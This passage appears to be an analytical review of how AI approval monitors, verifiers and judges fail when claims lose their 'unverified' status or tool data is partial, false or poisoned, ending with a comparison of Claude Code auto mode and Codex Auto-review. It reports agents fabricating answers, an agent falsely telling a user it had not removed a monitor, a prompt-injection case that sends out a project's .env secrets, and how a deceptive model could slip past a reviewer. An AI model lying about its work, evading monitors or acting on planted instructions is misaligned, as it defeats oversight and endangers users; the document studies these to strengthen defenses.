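| Monitor | Risky actions approved: marker intact / after the chain | Safe actions approved: marker intact / after the chain |
|---|---|---|
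| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% / 81% | 43% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% / 67% | 53% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% / 57% | 0% / 100% |

Approval of risky actions rose to between 57% and 81% after the chain, with no attacker involved. But the monitors also did poorly before it. With the marker intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused everything, including the request to restart the test server. On average, the three monitors approved 32% of safe actions and 3% of risky ones with the marker, a gap of 29 points. After the chain, they approved 100% of safe actions and 68% of risky ones, a gap of 32 points. The marker made the monitors more cautious about everything without helping them identify the actions that needed authorization.

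The missing caveat also accounts for only part of the rise in approval. Hu added an "unverified" tag to the end of the 15 risky notes that had lost the caveat. Approval fell by 15 to 27 points, to between 41% and 69%, but monitors had approved the original notes with the caveat only 0% to 8% of the time. Eleven of the 15 notes had also lost the claim of authorization, leaving only a request, so a monitor that approved one of them was not relying on a claim of authorization. Summarizing and compressing also make a message shorter and more assertive, which seems to raise approval too.

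A better summarizer, Llama-3.1-8B, kept the wording of the caveat in 98% of cases, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But approval of risky actions fell only from 58% to 48% for one monitor and from 53% to 43% for the other, and with 40 items those drops could be due to chance.

According to Hu, the caveat survives in the wrong place. The summary makes the authorization its main statement and puts the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where the reader may not connect the two. In a small test that supports this explanation, moving the tag from the end to directly beside the claim lowered Qwen2.5-7B's approval from 99% to 57% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 45% to 25%, but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. Only four notes per monitor still contained a claim to put the tag beside, so the result is only suggestive.

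The memory compressor may be equally responsible. It was still in the pipeline, and when Hu tested it alone, it had dropped the caveat from 60% of notes. In a separate test without a compressor, summaries by Llama-3.1-8B raised approval by only 6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good summarizer's sentence order causes most of the damage. Testing the better summarizer without the memory step, on the same items and monitors, would separate the two explanations.

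### Telling the monitor to reject unverified claims

If the problem is that monitors assume authorization is verified when the note doesn't say so, an operator can tell them not to. Hu added an instruction that authorization counts only if the note marks it as verified, and that the monitor must otherwise refuse or escalate, whoever makes the claim. A monitor that followed this instruction would refuse the risky actions with or without the marker, so the status-loss effect would be zero. It would still approve safe requests with verified authorization.

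Of the six open models tested, only Qwen2.5-14B behaved this way. Its status-loss effect disappeared, and it approved 99% of the legitimate, verified requests. The effect also disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B, but it now refused 30% of the verified requests. Llama-3.1-8B approved 2% of them, which makes it useless as a monitor. Mistral-7B approved 63% and Qwen2.5-3B 54%. Qwen2.5-1.5B approved every verified request, but its status-loss effect grew.

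Hu counts that last result as the instruction backfiring, which may be too harsh. The effect is the difference between the approval rates for bare claims and for claims marked unverified. It grows if the model starts refusing the marked claims while still approving bare ones, which would make the model safer than before. Without the two separate rates, we can't tell whether a larger effect means the model got better or worse.

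Even where the instruction succeeded, with Qwen2.5-14B, it replaced one unchecked premise, "this is authorized", with another, "this is verified". In these tests "verified" is just a word in the note, with no record behind it. A monitor that approves whenever it reads the word will also approve when a careless summarizer or a dishonest agent writes it.

Hu concludes that the status should be sent as a separate piece of data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. Formatting alone does not ensure that the status survives if a model still rewrites the message. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the status in all 40 of its summaries when it arrived as ordinary prose, but in only 10% when it arrived as a labelled data field. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in roughly 20% to 25% of summaries when it arrived as prose and 85% to 88% when it arrived as a field.

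### A verifier that reads the conversation

A monitor that reads the original conversation does not depend on a summarizer to preserve the caveat. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built such a monitor for customer-service agents in *PolicyGuard*. Before any call that would change a record, the verifier reads the full dialogue, the written policy and a checklist that a model generated from the policy. It then passes the call, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. In *PolicyGuide*, another paper by the three, the verifier treats only tool results as established facts, and the PolicyGuard prompt contains much the same rule.

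The dialogue is essential because about two thirds of the airline policy in the test depends on something said in the conversation or read from a tool earlier, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from a version without the checklist, the agent's success on tasks that required a legitimate change fell from 26% to zero out of 104 attempts.

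The main test uses 50 airline tasks with simulated customers, and a task counts as a success only if the agent handles it correctly in all four attempts. The verifier raised the success rate from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 24 of the tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and with the verifier the agents got all 24 right.

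Kang and colleagues then had the simulated customers in those 24 tasks insist that a supervisor had already approved the request. In a second test, the customers insisted that they had completed the required checks earlier. GPT 5.4 was again both agent and verifier.

| Forbidden requests handled correctly in all four attempts | No false claim | False supervisor approval | False completed checks |
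|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Verifier with the policy only | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Verifier with the policy and checklist | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The full verifier's score fell by three tasks when a supervisor's approval was claimed. That drop is small compared with the shifts of 50 to 90 points in Hu's experiments, and it may be partly chance, since one bad attempt in four is enough to fail a task. The scoring also covers everything the agent does, so a task can fail even if the verifier did not approve the forbidden call.

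Kang and colleagues credit the rule about trusting tool results over customers' claims, but they did not run the attack on a verifier without it. Other differences from Hu's set-up could matter as much. GPT 5.4 is far stronger than most of Hu's monitors. It also reads the claim in the customer's own words, in a conversation that shows the customer wants something. Hu's monitors read a flat statement that the action is authorized, with no sign of who first made the claim or why.

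Blocking more actions can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. In one task, the agent succeeded in all four attempts without a verifier but in only one of four with the Gemini verifier. The verifier rejected a customer's clear agreement to the changes and the payment because the customer did not say the literal word "yes".

The verifier checked the agent's claims less strictly than the customer's. In the main test's forbidden-request tasks, the full version wrongly passed two calls, which Kang and colleagues examined. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed on the requested date. No tool result supported either claim. The simulated airline's system rejected the first call for insufficient balance and the second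 because it could not find the flight, so the benchmark still scored both tasks as successes.

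## What happens when the data itself is wrong?

In Hu's experiments, the original message contained a caveat that a monitor could have found by checking that message. Often the source contains no such warning. A query may return only half the rows of a table, or a status field may hold the wrong value, and the tool result looks like any other. The agent's claim then matches its source even though the source is wrong.

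Many monitors include a grounding check, which compares a claim with a named source. The check can show only that the two agree, as its designers generally know. The grading instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering software, describe the score as a measure of "grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness". Most experiments with wrong sources have tested agents, and only a few have tested monitors. The results need separate treatment because agents and monitors do different jobs.

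### Half a table and no error message

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Seven are obvious, such as a refused permission, a locked database or a timeout. The other two return damaged data. In the more harmful one, the tool returns part of the data and reports success.

Four agents attempted 30 multi-step tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. A run counted as a fabrication if the final answer stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. These are the outcomes for five of the faults:

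| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, reported as success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of the runs in the first row. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 had received only half the table, but it added up those rows correctly.

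Different faults affect different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on 27 tasks, making the same call fail at the same point and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. In every model, partial data led to more fabrication than an explicit denial did. The rates were 25% and 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but 37% and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

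In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned damaged data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would probably not have helped much, because the test environment damaged the repeated result too, but every task had another route that would have helped.

Telling the agents to report missing data and never to state a value that no tool had returned cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The instruction made no real difference under partial data (38% before, 40% after). An agent can follow it exactly and still report $32,000. Written reasoning reduced fabrication somewhat, since the rate under partial data rose from 38% to 52% when the agents had to act without it.

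### A monitor that recomputes the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared in the transcript, the monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent a correction. It also checks the final answer in up to four ways:

- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
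- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- For a sum, average or count, code recomputes the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
- A language model judges whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once. The design relies on code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, did badly. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

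The code-only variant in this table leaves out the language model's check of the final answer:

| | No monitor | Code-only variant | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure, all faults | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

This is a clear improvement across all faults combined. The two Llama agents improved most, from 19% to 39% correct and from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The benefit is doubtful for partial data, because each condition had only 324 runs and the changes in the last row could be due to chance.

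The revenue example shows why partial data gets past this monitor:

1. The tool returns half the rows and no error.
2. The step-by-step review begins only after an error, so it never begins.
3. The agent adds up the rows and reports $32,000.
4. A check of this figure against the tool results finds nothing wrong, because the rows that arrived do add up to $32,000. Recomputing the total gives the same number.
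5. The language model's check covers only whether the answer fits the question. Its prompt describes the numbers as "already verified as grounded" and tells the model not to judge them.

The full monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, but not all of these were misses. About 104 of the 324 runs ended in a fabrication, so at least 120 of the 224 must have ended in a correct answer or an honest failure. In some runs the fault also changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. The monitor could not tell these runs from the ones with missing rows, because neither produced an error. To notice the missing half, it would have needed a fact from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the full table.

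### When a second look helps

A result can also be complete and false. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with a program that runs each of the agent's tool calls normally, then changes the result before the agent reads it. The source table stays correct. In one example, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table lists $450,000 for Store B, but the agent reads $450,000 for Store A. Checking whether the amount is plausible doesn't catch the error, because the amount is right.

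They ran 118 data-analysis tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when results were false:

| Framework | Success, true results | Success, false results | Blind compliance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 37.6% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 52.9% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26.7% | 32% |

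Blind compliance means the agent gave the false answer without pointing out a problem or running a relevant new check. Recovery means it did either and then gave the right answer. Both rates cover only the runs in which the agent received a changed result, which were between 74% and 86% of all runs.

Blind compliance varied by model as well as by framework. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, it averaged 62% for GPT-5.4-mini, 40% for a Qwen model and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A low score doesn't guarantee right answers, because an agent that checks but still gives the false answer does not count as blindly compliant.

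To find out which extra checks help, Tao and Yin compared four procedures using Claude Haiku 4.5, again with false results:

| Procedure | Success with false results |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| Second attempt verifies the first answer | 90% |
| Verification, plus a checklist in both attempts | 97% |

Starting again worked at least as well as asking for verification. One reason is that the program changed only the first suitable result, so a second attempt could read true data with or without a request to verify. The verifying agent could read it too, but it also saw the first answer, which may have influenced it. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of agents solving mathematical problems, likewise corrupted at most one tool call per trial and found that making agents reflect on their results recovered much of the lost accuracy.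 Both tests favor rechecking because the error does not recur.

When Tao and Yin allowed the errors to recur, agents in 101 of 1,572 runs made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had also returned false data.

A controlled experiment shows how much a second query result matters after a false one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 questions about three public datasets in two stages. In the first stage, it received a false result and adopted it every time. In the second, it either reviewed its earlier work or started afresh, and received a new result for the same query.

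| Second result | Correct after starting afresh | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| True | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| False | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The prompt had warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. When the second result was false, only that one query was corrupted, so the agent could have found the truth by reading the raw rows or by dividing a sum by a count to check an average. It did not successfully run such a query in any of the 96 runs with a false second result.

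A program can do the rechecking instead. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a verifier reads every result twice and accepts it only if the two readings overlap by at least half. With 30% of readings corrupted, it accepted 527 of 1,043 results, none of them corrupted. This is roughly the share expected if both readings must be clean (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), so avoiding corrupted results meant discarding about half of all results. Across the corruption levels tested, the verifier raised a Qwen agent's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered a Llama agent's by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

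Comparing two readings of the data catches an error only if the error varies from one reading to the next. If a status field is itself wrong, both readings will agree and the comparison will miss the error. Most of the recoveries in Tao and Yin's study also depended on correct data, since the agents got back to the truth by relying on a correct source table. None of the 133 tasks in their original benchmark offered a second source with a separate origin.

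### When the stored record is false

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied false data in the store itself. The store was a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, with about 42 million entries describing a large body of software. In the main test, an agent had to say whether the software was protected against a common type of attack. The true records gave no sign of protection, and an agent that read them correctly reported that it could not confirm any. The false records indicated that the protection existed.

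Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had 30 trials. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the agent accepted the false claim. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers accepted it with added caveats, so on a stricter count its rate was 80%. A second false claim, about which version of a software package to use, succeeded in all 270 trials. The setting made a large difference, however:

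| Setting | Share of agents' answers that accepted the false claim |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, data from a tool | 100% for all nine models (80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the strict count) |
| Open-ended request for a security analysis | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 3%; GPT-5-mini: 7%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 55% |
| Same data pasted into the user's message | GPT-5.1: 0%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 97%; GPT-4o: 100% |
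| A second tool contradicts the store | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0%; GPT-5-mini: 25% |

When asked for an analysis, the models hedged instead of giving a verdict, so the low rates for open-ended requests do not show that they had detected anything. False data also had to be plausible to mislead the models. Three models always rejected crude fabrications and always accepted careful ones. Models also mostly refused to recommend recognisably dangerous code, whatever the store contained.

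Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that a general prompt to be suspicious did not help three models tell false data from true. When asked to reconsider whether any of the data might be unreliable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised an alarm in every trial, whether the data was false or true. GPT-5-mini did so in 96.7% of trials of each kind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. This is what we would expect if nothing in the transcript distinguished false data from true. When asked whether one particular entry might be a fabrication, the models caught it in 97% to 100% of trials, but whoever asks must already know which entry to suspect.

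The contradicting tool worked better, without any such hint. Most agents reported that the two sources disagreed, and many recommended an investigation. But each model had only ten trials, and the second source, whose search failed to find the protection, was clearer than real records often are.

False data can override what a model would otherwise get right. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested 14 models by giving them plausible but false results from three tools. The agents repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for a report from another agent and 35.5% for a code tool that did arithmetic. When a model had answered correctly without the tool, it still adopted the false result in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of cases, respectively. The stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also repeated the false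 search results, each about half the time.

The agents sometimes noticed the error. When two Qwen models repeated a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and gave the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on false search or code results warned the user. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch errors that can't be seen in the answer. Yang and colleagues did not test such a monitor, and the reasoning will probably show no doubt if the agent has no knowledge of its own to check the tool's result against, as with the status of order 4821.

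### Do monitors trust a wrong source too?

Apart from the monitor that recomputes answers, these results all concern agents. We might expect monitors to do better, because their only task is to look for problems and they read tool results as text in a transcript, without having made the calls themselves. GPT-5.1 accepted false data every time from a tool and never when the same data was in the user's message. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap for arithmetic, where six models adopted 40% of false results when they came from a code tool but only 2% when they came from a user. For web search, though, the source made almost no difference (75% and 77%). When nothing in the transcript shows that a result is false, a monitor is no more able to detect the error than the agent is.

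More direct evidence comes from judges, models that grade an answer against material supplied to them. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges general-knowledge and science questions paired with wrong reference answers. GPT-5 followed the wrong reference in 95% to nearly 100% of cases. GPT-4o did so in as few as 50% of cases, on one set of science questions, because it often rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training.

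Lee and colleagues count this as a failure, since a judge is supposed to grade by the reference. The same behavior would be welcome in a compliance monitor, but it depends on facts the model learned in training. The judges deferred more to the reference on questions whose answers change quickly, and whether a certain parcel has reached a warehouse is an extreme case. No model learned the answer in training, so a monitor has no basis for overriding the record.

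A wrong source can also lead a monitor to block correct output. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge's unfounded complaints about error-free answers rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer when it was given a plausible but wrong document to check them against.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports the test closest to a compliance monitor's work. LLM judges had to decide whether the document cited in an answer was still in force on a given date, a premise on which many rules depend. The documents were internet standards, which newer standards sometimes replace. The judge read the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, with explicit statements of the replacement removed. In some conditions it also received a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers had deleted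 the relevant entry, so the record wrongly listed the old document as in force.

| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Plus record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Plus record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Plus record, labelled an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
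| Plus record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, although it still had the documents that showed the error. With the "in force" wording, the judges missed 77 errors in total and raised no objection at all in 75 of those cases. Even the true statement "no replacement recorded" misled them.

Relying on the record makes sense when the record is good. A complete record let the judges catch 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. It also prevented most of their false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such documents when it had no record and none when it had one.

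Labelling the record as unverified or warning that it was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but also brought back the false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 10 of the 48 updated documents under the "unverified" label and 8 under the warning. The record was right about all of these, so a judge weighing it against the documents would have had no reason to flag more of them. The judges seem to have gone back to ignoring the record. Hu's monitors responded similarly to the word "unverified", becoming more cautious about both safe and risky actions.

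The judges left some errors unreported because their form had no option for reporting that the record and the documents disagreed. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other three judges used it for at most three each. Limiting a monitor to "approve" and "block" would lose warnings that a model like Gemini can give.

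## What do the approval systems now in use see?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what each monitor could read. Companies that run approval systems have to make the same decision, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made it differently for their widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. In Codex's Auto-review, a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox.

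Both systems are now in regular use. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 and began extending it to most of its other apps in October. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens, ran under Auto-review.

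The table compares what the two reviewers receive. The right-hand column is based on OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, published on 11 May 2026 according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026).

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes | The relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | The relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
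| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Facts from outside the transcript | A few, added by August 2026 | The reviewer can look things up but rarely does |

Many actions never reach either reviewer. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit them inside the project without review, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. Codex sends its reviewer only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, which made up about 7% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot. If an agent overwrites the wrong file inside the sandbox because of a mistaken belief, no reviewer checks that action. By contrast, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions that Claude Code never approves automatically, such as deleting certain critical directories.

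### Why Anthropic hides the tool results

Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a target is "definitely agent-owned", or that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. Hu's results for bare claims of authorization suggest that removing this text is a sensible precaution. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely told a user it had not removed a monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

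Anthropic guards against prompt injection by removing tool results from the classifier's input, so instructions planted in them can't affect its decisions. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file with a planted instruction and tries to send the project's `.env` file to an outside address. Such files typically hold passwords and keys. The classifier doesn't need the planted instruction to judge this action, because sending secrets to a stranger is wrong whatever prompted it. A separate program scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

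This works when the action is forbidden whatever the facts are. It works less well when the verdict depends on a fact that only a tool result contains. Suppose a user of a shared computing cluster writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. At least three different things could have happened:

- The agent looked up the user's jobs and found abc123.
- The agent searched by name and picked the closest match, which belongs to a colleague.
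- The agent made the identifier up.

The classifier receives the same request and the same call in all three cases, so it has to treat them alike. Anthropic acknowledges part of this limitation, noting that if the user never named the job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the identifier from a query or made it up. The company accepts this in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

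The full transcript contains useful evidence here, unlike in the case of the wrongly scanned parcel. The query result would show whether the agent invented the identifier. If the result listed each job's owner, it would also show which job was the colleague's.

Anthropic partly makes up for the missing evidence with a cautious rule in the classifier's prompt, which treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Cancelling the job with the closest name is one of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block. The classifier can't determine whose job it is, so it checks whether the user named the job. The same rule applies even when the agent has found the right job.

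This view would be nearly useless for the online shop, because the classifier would read the customer's request and the call `issue_refund(order: 4821, amount: 127)`, but not the return status. A false "received" could not mislead the classifier, but without the return status it could not apply the refund rule at all. Anthropic designed auto mode for coding, where many rules depend on what the user asked for and what the command does, and the classifier can usually see both.

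When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, which went further than the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision. Showing the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The post gives no figures for these comparisons. They are also weak evidence about rules that depend on facts in the tool results, because they tested whether an action exceeded the user's request, which a tool result often can't settle.

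When an agent delegates work to another agent, called a subagent, the subagent's transcript contains the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Every task therefore looks authorized to a classifier reading that transcript. This resembles the loss of the "unverified" marker in Hu's pipeline, except that the cause is the transcript's layout rather than a summarizer. Anthropic's system therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. A second check reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes, but can only attach a warning to the results.

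### Two stages

When an action reaches the classifier, a fast first stage decides whether to block it without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same input goes to a second stage that reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second rarely runs.

The post, dated 25 March 2026, reports these results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

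| | Share of 10,000 real calls wrongly blocked | Share of 52 real overeager actions missed | Share of 1,000 synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage wrongly flags about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and the second stage releases all but about 40 of them. That makes the system bearable to use, but the second stage also releases some actions it should have stopped. The first stage had correctly flagged more than half of the overeager actions that the system missed.

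Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and deserves credit for publishing it. But 17% is only about nine of 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic took each of the 52 actions from a real session in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If an agent deleted a colleague's data because a record listed the wrong owner, and nobody noticed, the case would not be in the set. The test therefore probably underrepresents false premises that look convincing to people.

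In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged how much the user had agreed to. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the agent tries to force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. The classifier detects the force-push but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one earlier action as permission for a similar one.

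These errors rest on a false premise, that the user authorized the action. The evidence in the transcript was true and complete, but the classifier read too much into the user's words. A more careful reader could avoid that mistake, whereas no reader of auto mode's transcript could work out who owns job abc123. The 17% therefore mainly measures misread consent. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix the problem, but every change it found did more harm than good.

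### What Anthropic added by August

By August 2026 the classifier received more than user messages and tool calls. Before a command that could discard work, such as `git reset --hard`, it now receives the repository's current status, which shows whether any changes haven't been saved to the project's history. Before the agent sends code to another repository, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

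Both additions supply a missing premise. `git reset --hard` can destroy a day's work if the repository has unsaved changes, but is harmless if it has none. The classifier could not tell which was the case from the command alone. The new information also describes the repository itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of context helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it the repository information and new rules for handling data. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate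 fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic changed the facts and the rules together, so the result doesn't show how much the facts contributed. The company also didn't publish a new false block rate, so we can't tell whether the classifier misses less just because it blocks more.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers added little to what auto mode caught. They caught 143 dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 137 of those. It also blocked 800 that testers approved. Both missed the remaining 110. However, the experiment tested attention and did not test the ability to doubt a false record.

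Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

That is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. A model judged harm from the session alone, so it would probably have missed harm that only outside records could reveal. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or staff depend on.

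### OpenAI's reviewer reads the evidence

Auto-review gives its reviewer much more information. The reviewer is a Codex agent, and it receives a compact transcript that typically includes the relevant tool results and the agent's messages to the user. If the agent had queried the cluster for the user's jobs, the reviewer could check whether abc123 was among them. If it were reviewing refunds, it could likewise read the status of order 4821 and block the payment if the order was marked "not shipped".

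This also exposes OpenAI's reviewer to everything Anthropic removes. A false "received" in a tool result would reach the reviewer as evidence, and so would an agent's confident statement that the user had agreed. When OpenAI tested the system with human and automated attackers, some misled the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe how those attacks worked, so we can't tell whether they used false facts, planted instructions or something else.

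The reviewer can also "perform read-only checks to gather missing context ...", according to OpenAI. In principle, it could run `git status` before approving a reset. OpenAI doesn't publish how often the reviewer checks, or whether it makes fewer mistakes when it does. A check would also be of limited use if the reviewer consulted the same wrong record as the agent.

Codex gives the reviewer better evidence of authorization when a user disagrees with a denial. The user can select the blocked action and approve it for a single retry. Codex then adds a marker for that exact action, which the reviewer reads before deciding again. Unlike the word "verified" in Hu's notes, this marker records something the user did. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions later, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

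Trębacz and colleagues published these results in April 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer at a low reasoning setting:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| The same, plus destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% denied |

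The 99.1% comes from requests that users at OpenAI had approved in March 2026. If those users were always right, the false block rate would be 0.9%. But people approve almost everything, so some of the requests may have been ones that should have been denied. If a false record had misled both the user and the reviewer, the approval would have counted as a success in the test.

OpenAI's lower miss rate on overeager actions (9.7%, against Anthropic's 17%) doesn't show that reading tool results helps, because the two tests differed in other ways. OpenAI used synthetic cases, while Anthropic used cases from real sessions. The companies also used different models and different definitions of what a reviewer should stop. Both sets of results are months old, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risks and at working out what users wanted.

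In a study that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times per model. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Most of that difference can't come from the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with neither sandbox nor reviewer, so OpenAI's two safeguards together stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The study did not test false records.

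OpenAI acknowledges that its Auto-review system does not guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

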